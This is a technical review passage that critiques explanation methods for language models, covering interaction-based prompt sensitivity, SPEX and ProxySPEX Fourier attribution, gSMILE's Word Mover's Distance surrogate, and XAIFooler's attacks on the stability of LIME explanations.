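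The models also agreed little about which words matter. The rank correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14, and the highest for any pair was 0.44. The models may depend on different words, but noise in the scores would produce the same disagreement. Scoring the words twice with the same model would help distinguish these explanations, because two models are unlikely to agree more closely than one model agrees with itself.

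Testing many words also calls for a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction, which Rauba and colleagues recommend for their general method, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0017 for thirty words. They used 500 random splits per test, so by the formula above the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or 0.0020, and no word could pass. Raising the number of splits to 600 would solve this with little extra computation, because the splits reuse the same answers. Generating enough answers to detect a real effect at the stricter threshold takes more computation.

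Most of the cost comes from generating those answers. A prompt of thirty words with three synonyms each has 90 edited versions, so generating 40 answers to each version and to the original makes 3,640 answers. The published procedure generates new answers to the original prompt for every synonym, which brings the total to 7,200. Generating 40 answers for each of LIME's 5,000 masks would take the total to about 200,000. Embedding the answers costs little by comparison, at most $13 for 50,000 perturbations by Rauba and colleagues' estimate. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) avoids generating new answers by scoring how probable the original answer remains after each edit.

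## Word combinations whose effects reverse when the template changes

Token probabilities avoid the noise of sampled answers, but a regression with one coefficient per word still cannot represent effects that depend on which other words are present. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured these joint effects directly in 50 open models. Changing only the capitalization or punctuation of the template around a question considerably changed most of the large joint effects and reversed many of them. It is less clear how much of the change comes from the models and how much from the calculation of joint effects, which can magnify small changes in the scores.

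### What an interaction measures

An interaction is the part of a model's score that appears only when a particular set of words is present together. Let $v(T)$ be the score when the prompt keeps only the words in $T$. The interaction of a set $S$ is
$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$
The sum adds $v(T)$ if $T$ leaves out an even number of the words in $S$ and subtracts it if $T$ leaves out an odd number. For two words, this is the score with both, minus the score with each alone, plus the score with neither. For "not bad", the interaction is $0.4-(-0.2)-(-0.8)+0=1.4$.

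With $z_1$ for "not" and $z_2$ for "bad", the whole example becomes
$$v=-0.2z_1-0.8z_2+1.4z_1z_2$$
A linear surrogate has no product term, so all of its error comes from the interaction. With the four masks weighted equally, its closest fit to $z_1z_2$ is $\tfrac12z_1+\tfrac12z_2-\tfrac14$, which is off by 0.25 on each mask. Multiplying this fit by 1.4 adds 0.7 to both coefficients, which turns -0.2 and -0.8 into +0.5 and -0.1, and leaves an error of 0.35 on each mask.

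Interactions, by contrast, reproduce the score on every mask exactly:
$$v(T)=v(\emptyset)+\sum_{S\subseteq T,\,S\neq\emptyset}I(S)$$
Qin and colleagues call this the universal matching property. A prompt of $n$ words has $2^n$ scores and $2^n$ interactions (counting the empty set), and the formula only converts one list into the other. The match would be just as exact for a table of random numbers, so it doesn't guarantee that interactions faithfully describe a model's reasoning, although Qin and colleagues treat it as if it does.

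A stronger claim is that interactions are sparse, meaning that only a few are large. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* under three conditions. No interaction can involve more than a certain number of words, the average score must rise as more words are present, and it must not fall too sharply as words are removed. Ren and colleagues consider these conditions common, but "not bad" violates the second, since its average score is 0 with no words, -0.5 with one and 0.4 with both. In the examples that Qin and colleagues checked, the largest 3% to 5% of interactions reproduced the scores on all masks with little error.

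To make the effects sparser, Qin and colleagues also use OR interactions, which count when at least one word of a set is present. In "The service was terrible and the food was awful", either "terrible" or "awful" is enough to make the review negative. Their program splits each score into an AND part and an OR part, and looks for the split that minimizes the sum of the absolute effects.

More than one way of dividing a score into effects can have the smallest total. Suppose a score rises by 1 for each of two words, with no joint effect. We can describe this as two single-word effects of 1, or as an AND effect of 1 plus an OR effect of 1. Both descriptions total 2, so the criterion doesn't determine which one to use. If the program returned different descriptions under two templates, the interactions would appear to have changed even though the scores were identical.

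### One question under two templates

Qin and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from ARC and from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. They masked words in the question and options, but not the template, by replacing them with a special token, usually the one a model reserves for unknown words or padding. The score was $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct letter. They wrote each question in five templates, which differed in details such as "Answers:" or "ANSWERS:", one colon or two, and "A." or "A)".

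On a question about which of four animals does *not* lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template made a model switch from the correct answer, dogs, to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to -0.06.

An interaction is salient if its size exceeds roughly a tenth of the largest one's. Across all questions where the answer changed, about half of the salient interactions reversed sign. Another 43% to 47% kept their sign but more than doubled in size or shrank to less than half, and only 2.7% to 6.8% stayed similar. Most salient interactions were also unstable when the answer stayed the same (60% to 80% in the individual cases that Qin and colleagues describe).

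We would also expect half of the effects to reverse if the effects under the two templates were unrelated, because their signs would then agree half the time by chance. We can make a similar comparison for the summary measure, Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity (IPS). For each interaction that is salient under at least one template, the absolute difference between its two values is divided by the average of their absolute values. IPS is the average of these ratios. The ratio is 0 for identical effects and 2, the maximum, for any reversal, even if one of the values is tiny.

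Two unrelated sets of effects with random signs and exponentially distributed sizes would have an average IPS of 1.5. On ARC, the models' IPS ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3, and only 12 of the 50 models were below 1.5. This shows that most models' interactions had little in common from one template to the next, but it does not prove that the effects are unrelated, because the 1.5 baseline depends on how the sizes are distributed.

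### Four factors that lower sensitivity

Qin and colleagues found four factors that reduced IPS:

- Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Llama-3-8B had an IPS of 1.66 before this training and 1.47 after it. OLMoE was an exception, with a slight increase.
- Size. In the Qwen2.5 series, IPS fell from 1.68 at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.27 at 72 billion. In OLMo-2, it hardly changed between 7 and 32 billion.
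- A dense design, in which every parameter takes part in every computation. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had an IPS of 1.48, compared with 1.58 for a mixture-of-experts model in the same series that uses 3 billion parameters at a time.
- Solved examples in the prompt, with most of the reduction coming from the first example.

The last result may be partly due to an instruction to answer with a single letter, which appeared in the prompts with examples but not in the five basic templates. Qin and colleagues ran this test on the pair of templates with the highest average sensitivity, and a pair chosen for an extreme result tends to look less extreme when measured again.

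Qin and colleagues then grouped interactions by size. Those involving up to a third of the words (up to four words in the question about eggs) were the most stable in every factor's comparison, and those involving more than two thirds were the least stable. All four factors mainly stabilised the small interactions and did little to stabilise the large ones. They call this unexpected because the small interactions were already the most stable. They report the same pattern for open-ended requests with paraphrased or reordered instructions. For these requests, they limited the number of masks by skipping very common words and merging others into phrases.

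Qin and colleagues also compared IPS with the similarity of the final hidden states under different templates. By cosine similarity, instruction tuning made the hidden states more alike in only 7 of 15 pairs of models. They take this as a weakness of hidden-state measures. The disagreement alone doesn't show which measure is right, but it counts in favor of IPS that it tends to be lower in models that give the same answer under different templates.

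### How small changes in the scores grow

An interaction among $k$ words is computed by adding and subtracting $2^k$ scores, each at full weight. If each score has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the interaction's error has standard deviation $2^{k/2}\sigma$. An error here can be any small shift in a score from one template to the other that is unrelated to the shifts on other masks. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn* (2023) derives the same growth for independent errors.

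A Shapley value or a regression coefficient averages the scores instead. Ren and colleagues point out that a word's Shapley value is the sum of all the interactions it belongs to, each divided equally among its members:
$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{I(S)}{|S|}$$
For "not", this gives $-0.2+1.4/2=0.5$, the coefficient from KernelSHAP. The interactions in this sum use many of the same scores with opposite signs, so most of their errors cancel. The table shows the resulting errors for a 13-word prompt with $\sigma=0.1$ when we use every mask.

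| Quantity | Standard deviation of its error |
|---|---|
| Interaction of 1 word | 0.14 |
| Interaction of 4 words | 0.40 |
| Interaction of 8 words | 1.6 |
| Interaction of all 13 words | 9.1 |
| Shapley value of one word | 0.016 |
| Equal-weight linear coefficient of one word | 0.002 |

Half of the interactions could therefore reverse while the score of each word hardly changes. Real changes would still affect the word scores. If a new template changed the interaction in "not bad" from 1.4 to -1.4, the Shapley value of "not" would fall from 0.5 to -0.9. The results of Qin and colleagues show that interactions are unstable, but not whether ordinary word scores are.

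Error growth could also produce the unexpected finding about the four factors. Suppose that two interactions, one among two words and the other among ten, both have a true size of 0.5, and that a larger model halves $\sigma$ from 0.2 to 0.1. The error of the two-word interaction falls from 0.4 to 0.2, so its sign becomes fairly reliable. The error of the ten-word interaction falls from 6.4 to 3.2, so its sign remains close to random. A uniform improvement in the scores would then appear to help only interactions among few words.

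The checks by Qin and colleagues do not rule this out. When they varied the threshold for salience, the ranking of models hardly changed (average rank correlation 0.99), but a large error can pass any threshold. We would also expect the link between IPS and changed answers under either explanation, because larger shifts in the scores would both change more answers and cause larger errors in the interactions.

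Experiments on other networks support the general concern. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) reports that when researchers added random noise to the input, the variance of interactions rose roughly exponentially with the number of members. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that noise does not cause the instability of large interactions, because the ratio of noise to signal was about the same for sets of every size. But that ratio describes the input, and the growth in the formula above happens later, when the formula combines the outputs.

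Sparsity is a better argument that noise does not play a large role. With independent errors of 0.1 on each mask, a typical interaction among six words would have an error of 0.8, and few such interactions would look negligible next to true effects of about 0.5. Errors on similar masks are probably correlated, which would make the interaction's error grow more slowly with the number of words, and an error that is the same on every mask cancels completely.

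Researchers could use the existing scores to determine whether the reversals contain information about particular combinations of words. They would take the difference between the two templates' scores on each mask, shuffle these differences among the masks, add them to the first template's scores, and recompute the interactions. If as many interactions reversed as in the real data, the reversals would contain no such information.

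### SPEX and the Fourier expansion

An explainer can include word combinations in its surrogate, but there are too many to try them all. A prompt of 100 words has about 75 million possible sets of five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for the few that matter by writing the scores as a Fourier expansion over masks:
$$v(T)=\sum_{S}F(S)\,(-1)^{|S\cap T|}$$
Each term adds $F(S)$ if the mask keeps an even number of the words in $S$, and subtracts it if the number is odd. For "not bad", the coefficients are -0.15 for the empty set, -0.25 for "not", 0.05 for "bad" and 0.35 for the pair. The pair's coefficient is a quarter of the interaction, and equals the size of the linear surrogate's error on each mask. Multiplying the single-word coefficients by -2 gives the surrogate's own coefficients, +0.5 for "not" and -0.1 for "bad".

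Each Fourier coefficient is an average over all masks, so its error does not grow with the size of the set, which is why Kang and colleagues chose this expansion. In the example with 13 words, the error would be 0.001 for every set. An earlier method, *Learning to Understand* (2024), searched for the interactions $I(S)$ directly. Kang and colleagues say it fails in practice because it amplifies noise. SPEX can convert its results back into interactions with
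$$I(S)=(-2)^{|S|}\sum_{T\supseteq S}F(T)$$
but this multiplies any remaining error by up to 4 for a pair and 1,024 for a set of ten.

SPEX works in four steps.

1. Choose the masks. SPEX uses three random patterns of 256 masks each. Within a pattern, the Fourier coefficients add up in 256 groups. If only a few coefficients are large, many groups contain just one of them.
2. Repeat each pattern with certain words switched from kept to removed or the reverse. A switch changes the sign of a coefficient if it affects an odd number of the words in that coefficient's set. Each set therefore has its own sequence of plus and minus signs.
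3. Identify the sets. SPEX takes its switches from an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages sent over a noisy line. It can therefore recognise a set even if noise has corrupted some of the signs.
4. Subtract the coefficients it has found, which may leave other groups with a single large coefficient, and repeat until it finds no more.

Kang and colleagues measured R² on 10,000 random masks per text. They tested a small classifier, DistilBERT, on film reviews, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on two sets of reading questions, DROP and HotpotQA. They masked words in the film reviews and DROP, and sentences in HotpotQA.

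| Dataset | Units in the text | SPEX | LIME | Coefficients SPEX found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 370 |
| Film reviews | 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 118 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 82 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 77 |
| DROP | 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 57 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 108 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 73 |

SPEX had a higher R² than LIME in every comparison, by between 0.05 and 0.49. Much of the improvement came from including pairs. On film reviews of 32 to 63 words, R² was 0.67 for LIME, 0.90 for a method that includes all pairs, and 0.93 for SPEX. On the shortest HotpotQA texts, including pairs raised R² from 0.38 to 0.63, adding triples raised it to 0.77, and adding sets of four raised it to 0.84. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several sentences, so larger sets should matter more there. Methods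 that include every combination quickly become too slow as texts get longer, whereas SPEX handled texts of more than 1,000 words.

SPEX depends on sparsity, and Kang and colleagues warn that it can fail when too many coefficients are large. At the setting used for these results, it also needs from about 16,000 model calls for the shortest texts to 43,000 for the longest. A text of 13 words has only 8,192 possible masks, so running all of them would take fewer calls.

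In one case, the result of a later edit agreed with a SPEX explanation. Kang and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered correctly 11.8% of the time. The problem included a closing remark about the strain of pulling the lever without stretching first, which is another reason not to pull it. SPEX nevertheless assigned negative effects to many words in the remark, and removing it raised accuracy to 20.8%.

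### ProxySPEX

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of model calls about tenfold, with equally good fits. They noticed that large Fourier coefficients tend to come in hierarchies, so if the coefficient for three words is large, the coefficients for the pairs among them usually are too. When they removed one word from a set with a large coefficient, the remaining set's coefficient was also among the largest more than 80% of the time.

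ProxySPEX masks the input at random many times, runs the model on each masked version, and fits gradient-boosted trees to the scores. Gradient-boosted trees are hundreds or thousands of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A tree can split on "bad" and then on "not", which suits combinations that build on smaller ones. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, without running the model again, and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the fit on film reviews and image captions.

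Butler and colleagues tested their method on texts of 256 to 512 words or 64 to 128 sentences, and on images with captions. On average, it fit about 15% to 25% better than a linear LASSO regression, and the advantage grew as they added masks. The method still needs $2n\log_2 n$ to $8n\log_2 n$ calls at the settings they tried, or 4,096 to 16,384 for a text of 256 words. The trees did poorly on simulated scores that depended on sets of five words but on none of the smaller sets within them.

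Part of the hierarchy follows from the mathematics. In the Fourier expansion, an AND interaction of size $I$ among $k$ words spreads over all $2^k$ subsets of those words, each with a coefficient of $I/2^k$ or $-I/2^k$. A pair produces four coefficients, each a quarter of the interaction's size, while a set of ten words produces 1,024, each 1/1,024 of its size. Qin and colleagues therefore describe a different kind of sparsity from the one SPEX needs. A single large interaction among ten words would be perfectly sparse in their sense, but SPEX would barely detect it.

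Such an interaction would barely affect R² either, because on average only 1 in 1,024 random masks keeps all ten words. But the full prompt contains all ten, so the interaction fully affects the output the user wants explained.

SPEX and ProxySPEX also fit a surrogate to one prompt at a time. If a model's scores really change with the template, an accurate surrogate has to change too. Qin and colleagues suggest using both methods to reduce the computation their own analysis needs. Comparing Fourier coefficients across templates would also avoid the growth in errors.

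## gSMILE: a linear fit to a model that does not respond smoothly

SPEX and ProxySPEX give the surrogate more terms. gSMILE (Generative SMILE) keeps one coefficient per word, but its surrogate instead predicts how much the model's answer changes when words are removed from the prompt. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, by Dehghani, Akram and colleagues, explains that the method needs only the generated text, so it also works on closed commercial models. It adapts SMILE, an extension of LIME by Aslansefat, Sorokos, Papadopoulos and others that uses statistical distances. The gSMILE paper states the smoothness assumption behind its regression and includes enough figures to check some of the assumption's consequences.

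### Measuring how far an answer moves

gSMILE compares texts by Word Mover's Distance, which Kusner, Sun and colleagues (2015) introduced in *From Word Embeddings To Document Distances*. Each text becomes a collection of words with shares that sum to 1. Let $p_k$ be the share of word $k$ in the first text, $q_l$ the share of word $l$ in the second, $d(k,l)$ the distance between their embeddings, and $T_{kl}$ the amount that moves from $k$ to $l$. The least total movement between the texts is then
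$$\text{WMD}=\min_{T\ge 0}\sum_{k,l}T_{kl}\,d(k,l),\qquad \sum_l T_{kl}=p_k,\quad \sum_k T_{kl}=q_l$$

Removing the grammatical words from "Obama speaks to the media in Illinois" and "The President greets the press in Chicago" leaves four words in each sentence, each with a weight of one quarter. The Word Mover's Distance matches "Obama" to "President", "speaks" to "greets", "media" to "press" and "Illinois" to "Chicago", and averages the distances between the four pairs.

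Two texts on the same topic can therefore be close without sharing a word, as *Linear-Complexity Relaxed Word Mover's Distance with GPU Acceleration* (2017) points out. This helps with paraphrases, but "the drug is safe" and "the drug is dangerous" can also be close, because opposites occur in similar sentences and embeddings often place them near each other. Word order has no effect, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have a distance of zero.

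### From answers to word scores

1. Make edited prompts by keeping some words and dropping others. Dehghani and colleagues also mention replacing words, but their conclusion lists that as future work, and Dehghani's thesis, *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, describes the edits as mainly removal or retention.
2. Generate an answer to the original prompt and to each edited one.
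3. Calculate $\Delta_j$, the Word Mover's Distance between the answer to edited prompt $j$ and the original answer.
4. Calculate $\delta_j$, the same distance between the two prompts, and turn it into a weight, $w_j=\exp(-(\delta_j/\sigma)^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the kernel width.
5. Fit the surrogate by choosing the coefficients $\theta$ that minimise
$$\sum_j w_j\left(\theta_0+\theta^{\top}z_j-\Delta_j\right)^2$$
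where $z_j$ is the mask.
6. Colour each word of the prompt by its coefficient.

An important word gets a negative coefficient because keeping it holds the answer close to the original. LIME's scores can show whether a word counts for or against a category, but gSMILE measures only how far the answer moves from the original, not in which direction.

The weights resemble LIME's more than the change in distance measure suggests. If an edit removes $m$ of a prompt's $n$ different words, the remaining words can stay where they are, and only the removed share $m/n$ has to move. The distance is $m/n$ times the average distance that this share travels, so deleting "not" from a thirty-word prompt is again a tiny edit.

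Dehghani and colleagues also describe a filter that drops edits with no statistically significant effect. It pools the embeddings from the two answers, draws two random groups from the pool 100,000 times, and counts how often these groups are further apart than the real answers. The filter draws each group separately instead of splitting the pool in two, as the test by Rauba and colleagues does, so the groups overlap and look too similar. This overlap would raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 17% in a comparison of averages with large groups of equal size.

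A worse problem is that the filter drops edits that leave the answer unchanged, which the regression needs to identify words that don't matter. If "meaning" is the only word in a question that affects the answer, the filter drops every edit that keeps it. The word is then missing from all the remaining edits, so the regression cannot estimate its coefficient. In the fidelity experiment described below, at least, the filter seems to have dropped nothing, because the reported adjusted R² values match a calculation that counts every edit.

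### The argument from smoothness

If a model's output distribution satisfies the Lipschitz condition, the distances that gSMILE fits satisfy it too, by the triangle inequality. The Taylor expansion is the weak step, because the distance reaches its minimum, zero, at the original prompt.

A Lipschitz function of continuous variables has a slope almost everywhere, but the distance from the original answer usually has none at the original prompt. Suppose edits can be arbitrarily small, and an edit $h$ moves the answer's embedding by $Jh$, where $J$ is a fixed matrix. The distance from the original answer is then
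$$D(h)=\|Jh\|$$
An edit and its opposite give the same distance, whereas a linear function would give opposite values, so $D$ has a corner at the original prompt unless no edit has any effect. Squaring the distance removes the corner but leaves a slope of zero there. If two edits move the answer by $v_1$ and $v_2$, the squared distance after both is
$$\|v_1+v_2\|^2=\|v_1\|^2+\|v_2\|^2+2\,v_1\cdot v_2$$
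where the last term is an interaction between the edits.

Deletion goes in only one direction, so the corner alone doesn't rule out a good linear fit. The distances would add up exactly if every deletion moved the answer the same way, but they stop adding up when deletions move it in different directions. Suppose a prompt asks a model to take 8, double it and halve it, and the model answers 8. Without "double it" the answer is 4, without "halve it" it is 16, and without both it is 8 again. Measured in doublings, the two deletions change the answer by -1 and +1, which add up to the zero change from deleting both. But the distances from the original answer in the four cases are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so a surrogate that weights the four cases equally gives both instructions a coefficient of zero.

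It is probably more common for any serious damage to a prompt to produce the same vague reply. With two words, the distances are then 0, 1, 1 and 1, and R² is 0.67. So gSMILE can fit badly even when the underlying responses are additive, because it reduces each answer to a distance.

The formula also compares the model's probability distributions over all possible answers, but the procedure draws only one answer from each, so an edit that hardly changes the distribution can still produce a very different text. Dehghani and colleagues add a bound on the Wasserstein distance, of which Word Mover's Distance is an example:
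$$W(p,q)\le \operatorname{diam}(\mathcal{Y})\cdot\operatorname{TV}(p,q)$$
Here $\operatorname{diam}(\mathcal{Y})$ is the largest possible distance between two answers, and $\operatorname{TV}$, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. For long answers, this bound rules out almost nothing. In the earlier example of two nearly tied tokens, the edit shifted 0.0075 of the probability from one to the other. If it did so at every position, the general upper limit on $\operatorname{TV}$ for the whole answer would be the sum of these shifts, which passes 1 at 134 tokens.

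In the part of their limitations list that singles out English, Dehghani and colleagues acknowledge the main difficulty, which is that disproportionate changes in output challenge the local smoothness the regression requires and can make explanations less stable. In *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, Dehghani strengthens "challenges" to "undermines" and adds that linear surrogates may be insufficient for highly non-linear systems. This addition is closer to the problem, because large jumps don't spoil a linear fit if their effects add up, as in the model that scored 1,000 for "please".

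### One added symbol

Dehghani and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and Claude 2.1, both from 2023, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, from 2024. Because these models are old, their scores are a poor guide to how current models respond to edits. The scores are still useful for judging the method, since the problems with its target and its regression would arise with any model.

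The gSMILE researchers measured explanation stability by adding one meaningless token (three asterisks, according to the thesis) to the end of each of ten prompts and rerunning the analysis. They compared the important words before and after with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of words in both sets by the number in at least one. In a separate experiment, they ran the analysis ten times on the same prompt, "What is the meaning of life?", with 64 edits per run.

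| Model | Jaccard index after the added token | Standard deviation of word scores over identical runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.45 | 0.066 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.033 |

If both sets have the same size, an index of 0.44 means that 61% of the important words stayed the same, and 0.62 means 77%. How good these scores are depends on how many of the prompt's words count as important. Two random choices of three words out of six have an average index of 0.37, which rises to 0.52 for four words out of six. For short prompts, the scores for Llama and Claude could therefore be close to chance.

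The identical runs help separate the effect of the asterisks from ordinary variation. GPT-3.5's word scores hardly changed between them, so if its other prompts behaved like this one, the added token caused most of the loss of overlap. With Llama and Claude, some of the loss may have occurred even without the edit. A Jaccard index for two identical runs would have shown how much.

gSMILE is especially exposed to such changes because it measures everything from a single reference answer. Suppose a model has only two possible answers to a prompt and its edited versions, at a distance of 1 from each other. If the asterisks switch the original answer from one to the other, every distance of 0 becomes 1 and every 1 becomes 0. All the coefficients change sign, even if the model answers each edited prompt exactly as before.

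The same dependence complicates comparisons between prompts. When Dehghani and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about the meaning of life "from men's perspective" and "from women's perspective", "women" tended to score higher than "men", which they interpret as a possible sign of bias. But each score measures change from a different answer. A higher score for "women" shows that deleting the word changed the wording of its answer more, which could happen for many reasons.

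### Why R² fell with more edits

The fidelity results also come from the question "What is the meaning of life?". Dehghani and colleagues fitted the surrogate with 32, 64, 128 and 256 edits and reported a weighted R² and a weighted mean squared error for each. Dividing the error by $1-R^2$ gives the weighted variance of the distances, which is the variation the surrogate had to predict.

| Edits | R², GPT-3.5 | R², Llama 3.1 | R², Claude 2.1 | Variance, GPT-3.5 | Variance, Llama 3.1 | Variance, Claude 2.1 |
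|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.134 | 0.126 | 0.132 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.018 |
| 128 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.059 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 256 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.026 |

Six words allow only $2^6=64$ masks, one of them empty. If the edits only keep or drop words, a run with 256 edits must repeat masks, and random sampling would draw each one four times on average. The larger runs therefore add few new masks after about the first hundred edits.

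Overfitting is one possible explanation for the fall. A surrogate with six coefficients can fit some of the noise in a small sample, and with 32 random outputs it would reach an average R² of 0.19. The adjusted R², which corrects for this, also falls between 32 and 256 edits, from 0.64 to 0.41 for GPT-3.5, 0.64 to 0.22 for Llama and 0.65 to 0.25 for Claude. If the figures at 256 edits are close to the true fit, overfitting to 32 equally weighted edits should raise R² only to between about 0.37 and 0.53, well below 0.7.

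However, the adjustment ignores the edits' unequal weights. If a few edits close to the original prompt have most of the weight, the surrogate effectively has fewer points to fit. The effective number is
$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$
which equals 32 only if all 32 weights are the same. If the kernel width made the effective number as low as about 11 to 13, overfitting could account for the whole fall.

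Random draws from the same 64 masks should have a similar spread whatever the number of draws, but the table shows Llama's variance falling by a factor of 16 as the runs got larger. Something besides the number of edits probably changed. For instance, if the software divides all distances by the largest one in the run, a single extreme answer in a larger run would shrink the other distances, and a linear surrogate would have trouble predicting that answer. The errors also mostly fell as the runs got larger, which Dehghani interprets in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* as an improvement in local fit. Llama's error fell by a factor of six, but the variance fell much more, so the surrogate explained a smaller share of it.

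The other main possibility is that a linear surrogate is wrong for this question. Low R² in the large runs could come from non-additive word effects or from random variation between answers. For GPT-3.5, the ten identical runs nearly rule out random variation. With 64 edits, a standard deviation of 0.005 in the word scores implies a standard deviation of at most about 0.02 in the individual distances. The corresponding variance is less than 1% of the variance the surrogate left unexplained in the run with 64 edits. So for GPT-3.5 the effects on this distance were non-additive, although repeatable switches between nearly tied tokens may be part of the reason. By the same rough calculation, random variation could explain all of the misfit for Llama and Claude.

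Repeated masks would allow a more direct check. In a run with 256 edits and 64 distinct masks, the differences among answers to the same mask measure random variation. Fitting the surrogate to the average distance for each mask would then show how much of the misfit remains. This requires no further calls to the model if the answers were saved.

The fidelity figures are also the main evidence for preferring Word Mover's Distance to the cosine distance that LIME uses. For GPT-3.5 on the same question, with about 30 edits, R² was 0.32 with cosine distance for both prompts and answers, and 0.71 with Word Mover's Distance for both. When Dehghani and colleagues changed only the distance between prompts, keeping Word Mover's Distance for the answers, R² was 0.42. Much of the advantage therefore depends on which edits get the most weight. The comparison also uses the sample size at which gSMILE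 had its highest R², and there is no equivalent figure for cosine distance with 256 edits. With 60 edits, gSMILE took only 5% to 9% longer than LIME, since most of the time goes on generating answers. An independent test of gSMILE appears later, alongside methods that score a fixed answer.

### Accuracy and "faithfulness"

Dehghani and colleagues measured what they call accuracy by marking the words they considered critical in ten prompts and comparing their choices with gSMILE's scores. One of their measures, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen critical word scores higher than a randomly chosen other word. It was 0.88 for Claude 2.1 and 0.84 for both other models. These are good results if the aim is to agree with people about which words ought to matter, but an explainer that ignored the model and always highlighted nouns such as "meaning" and "life" might do just as well.

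They then test "faithfulness", which usually means that an explanation reflects what the model actually used. They measure it by the correlation across models between AUROC and published benchmark accuracy (70% for GPT-3.5, 69% for Llama and 79% for Claude). The correlation is 0.994, but it rests on three points, two of which are almost identical. Three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would give a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 7% of the time. They would give one at least as strong as 0.80, the correlation found with the two other accuracy measures, about 40% of the time.

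This correlation could not show that the explanations are faithful, even with many more models, because it does not compare a word's score with that word's effect on the model. A direct test would check whether deleting the highest-scoring words changes the answer more than deleting the same number of other words, using edits that were not used to fit the surrogate.

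## Explanations that change when a sentence barely does

When two nearly identical prompts get different attributions, the edit may have changed how the model responds, or the explainer may only have drawn different random masks the second time. The stability scores of 0.44 to 0.62 in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* combine both effects. When a model samples its answers, that randomness adds a third source of variation. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that it also undermines the Shapley value's guarantees, which assume deterministic outputs. Text classifiers are easier to study because they return essentially the same probabilities each time they are given the same input.

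### Changing the explanation but not the prediction

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, wrote a program called XAIFooler that searches for small edits that change a LIME explanation but not the predicted class. Sinha and colleagues had run a similar test in 2021, but they used only 500 LIME samples per text and allowed edits to the top-ranked words. A word that is no longer in the text cannot keep its rank, so such edits change the explanation trivially. XAIFooler leaves the top words alone:

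1. Run LIME on the text. Set aside the top-ranked words and very common words such as "the".
2. Delete each remaining word in turn, and sort the words by how much its deletion changes the prediction.
3. Go down this list and try replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech. Run LIME on each resulting text.
4. Keep a replacement if it makes the explanation less similar to the original one, as long as the predicted class stays the same and the whole text keeps a similar meaning.
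5. Stop after replacing 10% of the words, or three words in short texts. (The appendix gives the limit as 20%.)

In one description of symptoms, the program replaced "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently". The predicted diagnosis stayed the same, but "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third to eleventh in the explanation's ranking of words.

The search needs a measure of similarity between two rankings. Burger and colleagues chose rank-biased overlap, which compares the top word of each list, then the top two, then the top three, and so on:
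$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{k}p^{d-1}\,\frac{|A_d\cap B_d|}{d}$$
Here $A_d$ and $B_d$ are the $d$ highest-ranked words in each list, $k$ is the greatest depth compared, and a smaller $p$ gives more weight to the top ranks. With $p=0.5$, swapping the first two words lowers the similarity by 0.5, while swapping the second and third lowers it by 0.125.

The choice of similarity measure can decide whether an attack counts as successful. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, a follow-up by Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), repeated the search on DistilBERT with nine measures and counted an attack as successful if the similarity fell below a threshold. For symptom descriptions and a threshold of 50%, the success rate was 24% with rank-biased overlap at $p=0.5$, 98% with the Jaccard index and 100% with a measure they call Kendall's tau. As they define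 it, Kendall's tau counts the positions at which the two lists have different words. If the bottom word moves to the top, every other word drops one place, and the lists appear to have nothing in common.

Most measures also treat a synonym as an unrelated word. In one of the follow-up's examples, "puked" replaced "vomit" in the text and ranked third in the explanation, as "vomit" had. A reader would see almost no difference, but a measure based on exact matches counts one word lost and another gained. Burger and colleagues therefore propose giving partial credit for synonyms.

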